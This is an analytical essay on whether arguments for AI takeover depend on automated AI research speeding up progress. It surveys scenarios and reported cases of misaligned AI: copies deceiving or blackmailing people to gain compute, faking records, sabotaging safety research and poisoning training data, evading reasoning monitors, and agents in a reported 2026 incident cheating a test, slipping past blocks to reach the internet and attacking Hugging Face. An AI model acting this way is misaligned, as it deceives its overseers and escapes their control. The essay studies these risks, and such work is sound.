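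Gradual progress is therefore relevant whether or not there is an intelligence explosion. This premise depends on the gap between the first AI that could win and the most capable AI that people have studied. If the gap is small, the new system will probably resemble the old one in most ways, although it may have a new opportunity. A large gap would make both the system and its opportunities unfamiliar.

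Faster research tends to widen the gap between successive models. Suppose a company trains a new leading model every three months and studies each one before training the next. At today's pace, each model is three months of progress ahead of the last. MacAskill's best guess is that full automation would bring three to five years of progress in one year, so each model would be 9 to 15 months of progress ahead of the last. With ten years of progress in one year, the gap would be 30 months, about the time between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The company could train models more often to keep the steps small, but it would then have less time to study each one.

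Small steps don't guarantee success either. If aligning superintelligence took ten steps, each with an independent 95% chance of going well, the chance of all ten going well would be only about 60%. The real chance could be higher if people can recover from a failure at an early step, or lower if a hidden fault passes from one generation of AI to the next, as in the "race" ending of *AI 2027*.

Without a jump, the book's near-certainty doesn't follow, but a serious risk of takeover does. Collier says she would have agreed with a book arguing that the chance of everyone dying is unacceptably high. MacAskill calls the risk of AI takeover high but not extremely high, for example 1% to 40%, and is himself towards the optimistic end. He thinks he may be more optimistic than people such as Carl Shulman largely because he expects a smaller software intelligence explosion, though he gives a much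 larger one a 10–20% probability. The size of the explosion people expect makes a real difference to how worried they are, even among those who reject the book's conclusion.

### Automated research as one task among many

Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann make a more cautious argument in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022). They consider AI that matches or exceeds human performance on a wide range of important tasks and is trained much like today's models. Such a system could learn that it is in training and what its evaluators reward, then deceive them to get high scores. It could also acquire goals that apply well beyond its training tasks, and gaining power would help it achieve those goals.

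Most of this concerns what training does to a model's goals, and it would apply just as well if progress were slow. Ngo and colleagues mention automated research when they discuss how misaligned AI might gain power. People could hand it increasingly important decisions, including how to design and build more advanced AI. It could also manipulate the people who rely on it, or develop new weapons. Doing AI research would let the AI influence its successors, and that influence would matter even if the successors took decades to build.

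The paper argues only that AI could pursue misaligned goals unless people make a substantial effort to prevent it, so it doesn't have to show that the effort would fail. A critic of the acceleration premise therefore has much less to attack. But Ngo and colleagues also say much less about how the AI would take over, and that part of their argument relies mostly on the AI's superhuman ability.

MIRI's own policy work also covers dangers that don't require an intelligence explosion. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher expect that AI will soon substantially outperform human experts at all intellectual work. The dangers they consider are loss of control, misuse, war between great powers and permanent authoritarian rule. They favour building the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and then using them.

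Automated AI research matters more to the alternatives they consider. In one, the United States races to build advanced AI and takes control of its development worldwide, which would probably require a decisive lead. Such a lead is much easier to get if research is extremely fast. In another, countries deter each other by threatening sabotage, which would work poorly if one country's AI could make several years of progress before anyone else noticed.

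The speed of software progress also affects how strict a halt would have to be. Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban owning more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, although leading training runs use tens of thousands. If the compute needed for a given result falls to a third each year, eight chips could replace 20,000 after about seven years. If automated research brought ten years of software progress in one, the same reduction would take less than nine months.

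## Arguments in which human-level AI is enough

Cotra's story about Magma assumes that enough copies of a human-level AI could overpower everyone else. Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that they could, even if no copy is much more capable than a skilled person. If he is right, an argument that AI could take over doesn't need to assume superintelligence. Other writers reach similar conclusions by pointing to a few dangerous skills, or to society's growing dependence on AI.

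An argument can leave out superintelligence and still rely on rapid research. AI might use that research to make more copies of itself, or to design robots that human engineers would take decades to develop. Whether an argument needs the acceleration premise therefore depends on how the AI gets its power.

### Karnofsky's population of copies

Karnofsky starts with two figures based on a report in which Cotra estimated how much compute transformative AI would need. Training a human-level system takes 10^30 calculations, and running one copy takes 10^14 calculations per second. A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so the compute used for training could instead provide:

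**10^30 ÷ (10^14 × 3.2 × 10^7) ≈ 300 million years of work**

The computing power used to train a human-level AI would be enough to run 300 million copies of it for a year each. That is over 100 times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. If the training run took three months, the same chips could run about 1.2 billion copies at once.

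The number of copies depends heavily on how much computation training takes. Davidson and Houlden's simulation assumes that 10^28 calculations would be enough to train a fully automated AI researcher. By Karnofsky's figure for the computation needed to run each copy, the same amount would run about 3 million copies for a year, which is less than a thousandth of the world's working-age population. This is also near the bottom of the range that Chan and colleagues reached by a different method.

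Karnofsky expects the population of AI copies to grow in two ways. The copies could earn money and use it to buy or rent more hardware. They could also research how to run more copies on the same hardware, which he says could lead to "explosive growth in the number of AIs". This second way is a software intelligence explosion that produces more copies instead of smarter ones, so the argument involves rapid research even though it appears not to.

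But Karnofsky doesn't need the acceleration premise to reach his numbers, though without it he would reach them somewhat later. At the 25-fold yearly growth that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect without any acceleration, 3 million copies would become 300 million in about 17 months. If software stopped improving and only the stock of chips grew, it would take about five years.

### From numbers to victory

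Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that people, "for some weird reason", keep building AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity. He considers whether these systems would win and leaves the question of why they would try for later.

In his main scenario, people give the AIs most of what they need to take over. Companies run huge numbers of copies because it is profitable, and gradually let them make business decisions and operate vehicles, robots and military drones. The copies mostly behave well while they wait for an opportunity. Now and then somebody catches one stealing or exploiting a security flaw, but people keep using AI.

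The copies then need a place to operate where people can't shut them down, which Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters". They could bribe, deceive or blackmail people into renting property and servers for them. They could also break into the systems of the company that runs them and fake its records, so a server farm appears to be earning money while they use it to plan a takeover. Or they could make a deal with a government.

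From the headquarters, the copies make money, buy more computers and build factories and weapons. They might soon have enough weapons and human allies that governments would hesitate to attack them, as they would with many small countries today. AI systems around the world then join in. People can shut down the ones they notice, but they then lose their own AI systems and robots while the headquarters keeps growing.

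Karnofsky also considers a world in which people deliberately run very few human-level AIs. This would leave a lot of spare computing power for anyone who could rent it, a situation Carl Shulman describes as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single escaped AI could make a few copies of itself, recruit some people, and look to outsiders like a trading firm renting servers.

A plot among hundreds of millions of copies would be hard to hide. Karnofsky says little about how they would coordinate, beyond suggesting that they could open email accounts and write to one another. He expects warning signs, but points out that people in revolutions often start fighting very quickly once they see a real chance of winning.

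This comparison only partly helps him. An AI company can make a thousand copies of a model it suspects and offer each one a different fake chance to join the rebellion, which a government can't do with a suspected rebel. But copies of the same model would probably have the same goals, so the plot might have no traitors. The OpenAI agents that set up their own message board in July 2026 show that AI systems can already coordinate without permission, but they did so during one set of tests, and people found out. Hiding a conspiracy for years, across many companies, would be much harder.

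The copies also need chips and electricity, which people control. Karnofsky accepts that this would make a takeover harder, but thinks a large population of copies would probably find a way to protect itself from shutdown. It might hide underground or divide itself among several sites.

By his own figures, most of the population probably couldn't hide. If one chip performs 10^15 calculations per second and uses a kilowatt of electricity, including cooling, it can run ten copies. A million copies would need 100,000 chips and 100 megawatts, as much as a large data centre uses. Three hundred million would need 30 gigawatts, about as much as thirty large nuclear reactors produce. More efficient chips would reduce these numbers, but most copies would probably still have to run in data centres that people own. To avoid being switched off, they would have to deceive the owners or be so useful that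 nobody dared to do it.

A final objection is that people command the armies and police. Karnofsky replies that AI systems could recruit human allies, operate machines remotely, and take over military equipment that AI already runs. He asks us to imagine a huge population of highly skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. We would be right to worry about them, so the comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks that AI is harmless without a body. It is a poor answer to the objection that AI depends on us, because we might be able to cut off an AI's electricity but couldn't cut off the other planet's.

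Rival companies and governments would also have AI systems, which might keep each other in check. Karnofsky answers that this wouldn't help if the systems coordinated against people, because the outcome would then depend on the total strength of each side. That follows from his assumptions, but they are strong ones, since systems from different developers might have different goals, and some might do better by reporting a plot than by joining it.

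Karnofsky's argument doesn't require AI to speed up AI research, but it does require two other premises. The first is that AI will run a large part of the economy, and preferably the military, before people learn to detect a conspiracy among AI systems. The second is that these systems will prefer each other's victory to ours. Rapid AI research would make the first premise less important, because a superintelligence could win from a much weaker starting position.

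### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, spends much more time on why AI would seek power and why people would deploy it anyway. His argument, in a report for Open Philanthropy, is that by 2070:

1. People will be able to build AI systems of a certain powerful kind at a feasible cost.
2. They will have strong incentives to build and use them.
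3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that cause enormous damage, for example over a trillion dollars' worth.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. This will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

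Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that can make and carry out plans, understand what they could do with more power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. These systems don't have to be superintelligent, or even human-level, since an AI could qualify by being a superb hacker and strategist while being useless at many ordinary jobs. Carlsmith acknowledges that this threshold includes some systems that might not be very threatening, even collectively.

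Carlsmith's argument also doesn't assume a dramatic "take-off". He distinguishes five kinds, which people often treat as one: very fast AI progress, a sharp break with past trends, one group getting far ahead, an intelligence explosion, and a single system that repeatedly improves itself. He thinks that serious risks can arise without any of these.

The low threshold makes premise 1 easier to defend but premise 5 harder. As Carlsmith points out, an AI that outperforms the best individual workers may still lose to the best human organisations, especially if those organisations have trustworthy AI. To improve itself, the AI might need data, experiments and a lot of compute. Factories that make advanced chips cost billions of dollars, and a secret weapons laboratory is hard to run. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that people would contain even quite harmful attempts to gain power, and then respond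 with new laws, product recalls or international agreements.

People might fail to correct the problem even with plenty of time. One reason, which Cotra also gives, is that penalising bad behaviour may only teach a model to avoid getting caught. More capable systems would also be better at predicting which attempts would fail, so the number of incidents could fall even though the systems were no better aligned. Some developers would go ahead despite the warnings, which would put pressure on the more careful ones to keep up.

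Carlsmith compares the risk from AI to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, but the problem is still getting worse. This is a good reason not to assume that a long warning will be enough. But the comparison may be too pessimistic, because Carlsmith notes that the harm from AI could be more immediate and easier to trace to its source. He also cites nuclear power, which countries such as the United States cut back severely after a few prominent accidents, perhaps more than they should have.

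Carlsmith treats automated research as one of the main reasons correction could fail, because it might leave people little time to learn from each failure. The acceleration premise therefore supports premise 5, but Carlsmith's other reasons for premise 5 don't depend on it.

He also doesn't need premise 5 to be very likely. In 2021 he estimated about a 5% chance of this kind of catastrophe by 2070, and in 2022 he raised the estimate to over 10%. Since he gave premise 1 a 65% chance, the original estimate implies only about an 8% chance that the other five premises are all true if the first is. Someone who rejects the acceleration premise should probably give a lower estimate, but even a few per cent chance of a permanent catastrophe is a serious risk.

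### A few dangerous skills

A philosophical argument from 2024 uses almost the same threshold as Carlsmith but reaches a much stronger conclusion, that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Its premises are that people will be able to build AI capable of this, that they will build it, that some of it will be misaligned, and that some of the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity. The conclusion follows almost immediately from these premises because "capable" here means that the AI would succeed if it tried.

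With that definition, the argument depends mostly on its first premise. Besides AI's superior abilities, three kinds of evidence support this premise: AI can think fast and copy itself, it might design better AI, and people might give it control of important infrastructure. The argument explicitly doesn't require an intelligence explosion, and the first and third kinds of evidence still apply without rapid self-improvement. But these are reasons to think that AI would have advantages in a conflict, and they are far from showing that it would win. The distant deadline supports the premise more, because even slow research could produce far more capable AI by 2100.

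Kaj Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018) suggests asking which abilities an AI would need to be dangerous, and how much of each. He calls these "crucial capabilities", such as biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation. The required level depends on the opposition, since the same virus is less dangerous to a world with good vaccines. It also depends on what the AI controls. Sotala points out that anyone with authority over a large nuclear arsenal could start a world war with ordinary human intelligence. The book chapter he is summarising, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, argues that crucial capabilities could appear anywhere between narrow AI and superintelligence.

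Sotala also sets a lower threshold for success than Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. He introduces a "major strategic advantage", which is enough power to threaten a catastrophe that kills ten million people or more. This is a sensible thing to worry about, but it isn't takeover, because an AI could kill that many people and be shut down without gaining lasting control over anything.

Sotala suggests that a catastrophe could weaken institutions enough for the next out-of-control AI to do even more damage. This is possible, but Karnofsky observes that civilisation went through the last century's world wars without seeming to come very close to collapse. The survivors of an AI attack would also have a very good reason to restrict AI.

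Only one of Sotala's four example scenarios includes an intelligence explosion. In another, Google's leaders rely on an AI adviser that is right so often that they follow its advice even as the decisions become more questionable. The AI secretly sabotages other AI projects until Google dominates the world. It doesn't need to escape because it is already effectively in charge.

In a third scenario, several misaligned AIs attack even though they will probably lose, because each expects a more capable rival to win if it waits. Rapid AI research makes waiting riskier. Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of success today and would have a 50% chance in a year if no rival overtook it first. Waiting is better as long as it has more than a 10% chance of not being overtaken that year. If research is so fast that a successor will almost certainly replace it within months, it has a better chance if it attacks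 now. If research does not accelerate, reckless early attacks are less likely, although a patient AI would have more time to prepare.

### Losing control slowly

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two related ways people could lose control without a sudden attack by a single AI. In the first, AI makes people much better at achieving whatever they can measure. A police force can reduce the number of reported crimes by preventing crime or by suppressing complaints, and a system trained only to lower the number may do either. The same thing happens with company profits and laws that seem to help people. Society becomes too complicated for anyone to understand, and the systems that run it obstruct large attempts at reform.

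In the second scenario, training produces some systems that seek influence, and they behave well because doing so gains them more of it. Eventually people depend on so many automated systems that they couldn't recover if a lot of them failed at once, and the influence-seeking systems no longer have a reason to cooperate. A war or a cyberattack might set off the collapse. Or there might be no visible collapse, and military leaders would give an order one day and find that nothing happened.

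Christiano treats rapid progress as a risk factor and writes that he would be scared even with several years. But his account of police forces, companies and armies gradually handing over control fits the acceleration premise rather badly, and is more plausible if research is slow. He notes that the faster AI improves, the less likely it is to spread through society first. If it doesn't, the same problems would play out inside one AI laboratory.

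Christiano's argument requires AI that can out-think the people and automated monitors trying to catch it, so AI at exactly human level might not be enough. Ordinary progress could produce the more capable AI it requires. In the discussion below the post, Christiano said he expected dangerous AI to arrive only shortly before explosive technological change, so people might have little time between the first serious problems and a complete loss of control. His argument does not depend on this forecast.

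In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch makes competition the main cause of takeover. Companies adopt software that can do most of a manager's job, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. Highly automated companies in construction, utilities and manufacturing come to trade mostly with each other and form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone else. Their products are so cheap that regulators can't show any harm to consumers. By the time people agree that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't stop them. The companies eventually use up or destroy resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

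Critch then retells the story twice, once with engineers losing their jobs before managers and once with banks that automate to keep up. The outcome is the same. He compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant, who will get there whoever is in front. If he is right, fixing or shutting down one company's AI would achieve little, because another company would take over its role.

The slow versions of the story include a little automated AI research, since one company's engineering software upgrades the management software, but human engineers could do the same work. Rapid research is much more important in the fast version, where automated organisations start their own AI research programmes and, by about the fourth month, have designed most of the machines they need to run mines and factories. In the second year they have factories that take about six hours to assemble and each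 produce five more per day. At that rate, one factory would become a million in about eight days. This couldn't happen on Critch's timetable without an extraordinary burst of research, but he says he doesn't want readers to focus on speed, and the slow versions don't depend on rapid research.

The slow versions depend on governments failing to act for years. In Critch's version with automated banks, they fail because countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow rich, so stricter countries relax their own rules or lose influence. By then, shutting the companies down would mean a civil war against them and everyone who relies on them. This is plausible late in the story, but early on a few large countries could still agree to keep people in charge of particular decisions, and slow progress would give them more chances to do so.

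*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) makes the most general argument of this kind, that people could permanently lose influence over the economy and other social systems without any AI coordinating to seize power, and without "any single transformative advance" in AI capabilities. Institutions serve people partly because they need people. A government that raises most of its taxes from automated companies and relies on automated police has less reason to care what its citizens want.

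Of all these arguments, gradual disempowerment is the furthest from the acceleration premise, but it does need AI to keep improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. This criticism is fair, because institutions would continue to need people if AI stopped improving while it was still bad at many important jobs. But the argument doesn't assume that progress speeds up, so it remains intact without the acceleration premise.

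The word "gradual" can also be misleading. Mowshowitz points out in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that the process is gradual only compared with a sudden takeover and might take only a few years. If people lost their influence in three years, they would have about as little time to respond as under the acceleration premise. Over thirty years, they would have many elections in which to object, and anyone making the argument would have to explain why they didn't object or why objecting made no difference.

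A gradual loss of influence counts as takeover only if people later want control back and can't get it. Christiano and Critch both describe people failing to regain control, because AI systems resist reform or because companies are too well defended to shut down.

### The strike-out test applied to each argument

In the table, an argument that "holds" without the acceleration premise may still be weak for other reasons.

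| Argument | Ability required | Role of automated AI research | Time assumed | Result without the acceleration premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Superintelligence | Fits about ten years of algorithmic progress into one | A year or less after automation | Superintelligence comes later, and the case for losing control of it is weaker |
| *AI 2027* | Superintelligence | Produces each more capable successor | Nine months from superhuman coder to superintelligence | Fails as written |
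| Cotra | Many copies that are collectively far more capable than people | Multiplies and improves the copies, which is the best evidence that they could win | No date for the takeover, but explosive progress soon after deployment | Weaker, because it needs a separate argument that the copies could win |
| Bostrom | Superintelligence | One of several routes to superintelligence | Anything from days to decades, but a single dominant AI is likelier if the transition is fast | Holds later, with a single dominant AI less likely |
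| Yudkowsky and Soares | AI able to defeat humanity | One of many possible causes of a sudden jump | None | Holds later, but near-certain doom still requires a large jump |
| Ngo and colleagues | At or above human performance on many important tasks | One way for misaligned AI to gain influence | None | Holds, though it says little about how AI would win |
| Karnofsky | Human level, with a huge number of copies | An optional way to run more copies | Long enough for AI to spread through the economy | Holds if the copies can coordinate and avoid shutdown |
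| Carlsmith | Better than the best humans at some tasks that bring power | One reason people might fail to correct the problem | By 2070 | Less likely, but still a serious risk |
| The 2024 argument for disempowerment | Better than humans in some fields that bring power | One of several reasons to think AI could win | By 2100 | Holds, with less support for its first premise |
| Sotala | Enough skill in a dangerous field, such as cyberwarfare | Essential in one of four scenarios | Varies | Three scenarios remain, but some lead to catastrophe rather than takeover |
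| Christiano | Able to out-think the people and systems monitoring it | None needed | Several years or more | Holds, and fits the story better |
| Critch | Able to run companies without people | Minor in the slow versions and essential in the fast one | Years in the slow versions, and under two years for most of the fast one | The slow versions hold and the fast one fails |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Able to replace people in almost all social roles | None needed | No fixed period, but AI must keep improving | Holds, if people can't regain the influence they lose |

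## What automated research changes besides speed

An AI company that hands its research to AI loses some control over its next model even if that model arrives no sooner. Its staff used to choose the training data, write the training code and run the safety tests, and now AI does much of that work. Even without an intelligence explosion, a misaligned system in this position could influence later systems and hide the evidence.

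*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) separates the risks of automating research from the risks of rapid progress and sets a threshold for each. A company crosses the first when giving up its AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers. It crosses the second when its AI can quickly improve to catastrophic capabilities, for example within a year, with little compute or human help. Clymer and colleagues accept that AI may never reach the second threshold, but the first is much lower. If AI more than doubles what Anthropic's researchers produce, as Kwa thinks it probably does, Anthropic has probably already crossed the first threshold.

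### Losing the knowledge to find faults

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it. It uses the term "oversight gap" for the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets.

Automating research can create more work to check while leaving people less able to check it, because those who stop doing research lose the expertise. An engineer who has built a training system by hand may see at once that a result is too good to be true, but someone who has only ever approved AI-written summaries probably won't notice.

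Automation could also make oversight easier. AI agents leave much fuller records of their work than people do, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human employees wouldn't accept. Staff who no longer have to write code could check the agents' work instead, but they could also use the time to make AI more capable, which would leave more to oversee.

In *Where does the race to automate AI research end?*, a talk to other safety researchers, Lermen doubts that monitoring will keep up. People can read only a fixed amount, so they see a shrinking fraction of the agents' output as it grows. Other AI systems can summarise the rest and flag anything suspicious, but Lermen expects reviewers to become complacent. After five false alarms, a tired reviewer will probably dismiss the sixth alarm.

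The records may also become less informative. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning, at least in some tests. He thinks monitors that see both its reasoning and its actions could, for now, still catch sabotage attempts.

### Influence over successors

Clymer and colleagues describe several ways a misaligned research system could sabotage safety work. It could put harmful goals or dangerous knowledge into training data, falsify the results of safety experiments, or add bugs that delay them. Companies also use AI to judge the behaviour of other AI during training, and a misaligned judge could fail to report bad behaviour.

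OpenAI includes corrupted research in its list of threats. It warns that such research "may look like ordinary work and cause no immediate harm" but could compromise the safety measures for future models.

If a company discovers that a model is misaligned, the company can replace it, but this works less well if the faulty model helped to train the replacement. The fault could then last for many generations, whether each takes a month or two years. Slower research would give people more time to examine each generation, but they would still need a way to check it that didn't rely on the suspect system.

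A misaligned AI that wants its successor to share its goals has to solve an alignment problem too, and human researchers don't yet know how to do this reliably. It would be easier to weaken the safety work and leave the successor with some other unintended goal. That would be bad for people but might not help the AI much, so it is less clear why the AI would take the risk.

### Access to compute and to the models

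In Karnofsky's scenario, the AI copies have to find a headquarters with enough computers. AI systems that do research already use suitable ones. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues expect such systems to have permission to read a company's code, change it and run experiments. The systems might also be able to see how the company's security and monitoring work.

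A misaligned system could use this access to run what Clymer and colleagues call an "unauthorized internal deployment", in which AI uses the company's chips for unapproved work. If a company could run the equivalent of 20 million AI researchers, as Chan and colleagues estimate for expert-level AI, even a thousandth of that compute would support the equivalent of 20,000 unmonitored researchers.

Stix and colleagues imagine a company that tells an AI to "improve AI R&D". The AI does well, so the company gives it more resources and freedom. The AI then runs into obstacles such as long ethics reviews, and its training rewards it for quietly getting around them. Eventually it seeks power for its own sake, and has so much influence over the company's systems that the developers might not be able to regain control.

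This scenario requires little acceleration. In the accompanying calculation, algorithmic efficiency grows ninefold each year instead of threefold, so a year's progress takes six months. METR estimated about the same doubling of pace for Anthropic. Stix and colleagues expect further acceleration, but the AI could entrench itself without it.

People could still switch off the data centre, as with Karnofsky's copies. Anyone who bases a takeover argument on this access must therefore explain how the AI would avoid discovery until it could prevent or survive a shutdown.

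### Use inside a company before release

Avoiding discovery is easier if few people know the system exists. Companies use their most advanced models internally before releasing them, and may never release some. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that most legal duties to disclose information begin only at release. Customers and journalists can find faults in a public product and press the company to fix them, but they can't do this for a system they have never used.

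Existing law may already cover AI systems that companies use internally. Stix and colleagues examined over 20 enacted and proposed American and European legal texts and found that the word "deploy" could usually include internal use. But in a September 2026 article, Chan and colleagues judged that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover internal AI research or don't specify what companies must report.

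The gap between internal and public models was probably small in 2025. Most researchers interviewed by the news site Transformer for *When AI starts writing itself* thought the best internal models were only one release ahead, since companies need to impress investors. Davidson told Transformer that this might change once AI does most of the research, because a company could then gain more by keeping its best model to itself.

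In an October 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Cotra suggested that companies publish their best internal test scores every three months, whether or not they release anything. She also wanted to know what share of code changes AI had both mostly written and mostly reviewed. That share would be particularly useful because it measures how much of the work no person has properly checked.

### What happened at OpenAI

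In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents went far beyond the cybersecurity test they were taking. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings, they worked out how to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the cheat.

OpenAI had seen several signs of the problem before the attack, but nobody had connected them. According to Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, people at OpenAI first noticed unauthorised activity in May and blocked it, but agents kept finding other ways onto the internet. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The people who dealt with it didn't know about the agents' message board or understand why it mattered that agents were communicating.

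Some agents objected to parts of the attack on ethical grounds, and others carried on in their place. This suggests that a few well-behaved copies might not be enough to stop a plot.

Cotra, Greenblatt and METR's Hjalmar Wijk spent a total of six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They used AI to help analyse the agents' actions, but the agents' reasoning often swayed that AI. Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, which also reports that OpenAI limited the investigation to the week of the attack. So the incident also shows how hard it is to use AI to oversee AI, and how much outsiders depend on the company for access.

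Cotra calls the incident a "major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published on Planned Obsolescence. Engadget's coverage is less alarmed, and attributes the incident to a failure of safeguards in a research setting with fewer protections than a public product. Engadget is right that this doesn't mean a takeover is close. The agents were trying to get a better test score, and there is no sign that they sought lasting control over anything. But the research setting is little reassurance, because automated AI research would happen in the same kind of setting.

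### Automated safety research

The AI systems that create these problems could also help solve them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could find training methods that make other models less prone to ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, power seeking and flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes.

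For each behaviour, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a method, and used it to train a small model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five safety tests, and the agents shared what they had learned before trying again. They weren't allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model or train on the tests. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that made the small model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

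The agents found methods that worked for all ten behaviours. In each case the top method also improved the model's score on a safety test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Using several tests mattered because methods the agents developed against a single test didn't generalise.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each on a method. The researchers proposed ideas for seven of the behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The contest was unfair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But being able to make 150 attempts is an advantage of automation. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost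 about $960, not counting the chips for training, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

In a smaller study, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten behaviours. The released model scored 72% after Anthropic's full safety training. The comparison favours Sonnet 5, because it was trying to raise the early version's score on this kind of audit. The result is still impressive because the winning method used only about 2,400 examples.

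That small number is also a little worrying. If a few thousand AI-made examples can make a more capable model much safer, a misaligned AI might be able to do damage with a similar number. The damage might also be harder to notice than the improvement in this study, because people were already measuring the behaviour the examples were meant to change and might not be measuring the one a saboteur targets.

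Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, but in eight they tried to disguise a plan that broke the rules. None of the methods Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. They caution that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so a monitor that was good enough here might miss agents that try harder.

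### Why safety research might lag behind

Lermen argues that automation will speed up safety research less than capabilities research because success in safety research is harder to verify. An AI that solves a difficult programming problem must be able to program, but an AI that passes a test of good behaviour may have recognised the test and given the answer that people want. Researchers also disagree about what an aligned AI should do, for instance when its principles conflict.

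The trial by Chen and colleagues shows that Lermen's concern doesn't apply to all safety research, since agents can make quick progress on good tests where they exist. But Chen and colleagues share some of the concern. Some failures may appear only after an AI has worked on its own for days, so each experiment would be slow, and nobody can write a test for a failure they haven't thought of.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, explain how automated safety research could go wrong even if the AI isn't sabotaging it. Somebody eventually has to combine the evidence and judge whether the next model is safe. Human judgement on this is unreliable, so training an AI on human approval teaches it to make arguments that people find convincing. The remaining mistakes will tend to be those that reviewers are least likely to notice.

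The evidence may also be less independent than it looks. Suppose five safety tests would each miss a dangerous model 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is about 0.03%. If copies of one AI designed all the tests and gave them the same blind spot, the chance could be as high as 20%. Other sciences often recover from such mistakes because later experiments expose them. Bowkis and colleagues warn that in AI safety research, the mistake might be discovered only after a company has deployed a misaligned AI.

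Even without an intelligence explosion, automation could be dangerous if it speeds up safety research less than capabilities research. Suppose safety researchers need five more years at today's pace to learn how to align superintelligence, and other researchers need six to build it. If automation doubles the speed of both, the safety work still finishes first. If it doubles the speed of capabilities research but makes safety research only 1.5 times as fast, superintelligence arrives after three years and the safety work finishes four months later.

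One person in Lermen's audience objected that safety might gain more from automation because it has so few researchers now. If a company with 100 people working on safety and 5,000 on capabilities added 10,000 AI researchers to each group, the safety workforce would become 101 times as large and the capabilities workforce three times as large. Another audience member suggested that AI with exceptional mathematical ability might solve basic alignment problems that people have been unable to solve. Lermen thinks a large benefit to safety is possible but unlikely, partly because he expects companies to put most of their compute into capabilities.

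His argument about verification is a good reason to expect some kinds of safety research to lag, but it doesn't show that safety research as a whole will. The objection about numbers could outweigh it if companies divided their AI workforce evenly, so the outcome depends a great deal on what companies choose to do.

### The plan to redirect AI labour

The leading AI companies say they will make this choice in favour of safety when it matters. Wiblin summarises their plan as using AI to make AI safe once it becomes very powerful. Cotra told him that many people who worry about AI dismiss the idea as crazy, but she is "fairly optimistic" about it. People have often used a technology to deal with the problems it caused, as when criminals got cars and the police did too.

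The plan assumes that AI which people don't fully trust can still do safety work they can rely on. Cotra hopes that early systems can help control and align the next generation, which then does the same for the one after. Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar chain and note that it has to start with a system that isn't secretly pursuing its own goals. The trial by Chen and colleagues supports this assumption for faults that people can already measure.

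It also assumes there will be enough time. Cotra thinks the period between automated AI research and uncontrollably powerful superintelligence could be a year or less, although she also mentions two and six years. Besides alignment, the work to be done in that time includes defences against biological weapons and cyberattacks, and changes to political institutions, which people would have to agree on however quickly AI could draft them.

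Finally, companies would have to move a large share of their AI workforce away from making AI more capable, just when that work was most valuable. At the time of the interview, no company had committed to a particular share. A company that moved half of its AI researchers to safety might fall behind a rival that moved none, and this pressure would exist even if research were no faster than it is today.

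## How the takeover conclusion fares if automated research is slow

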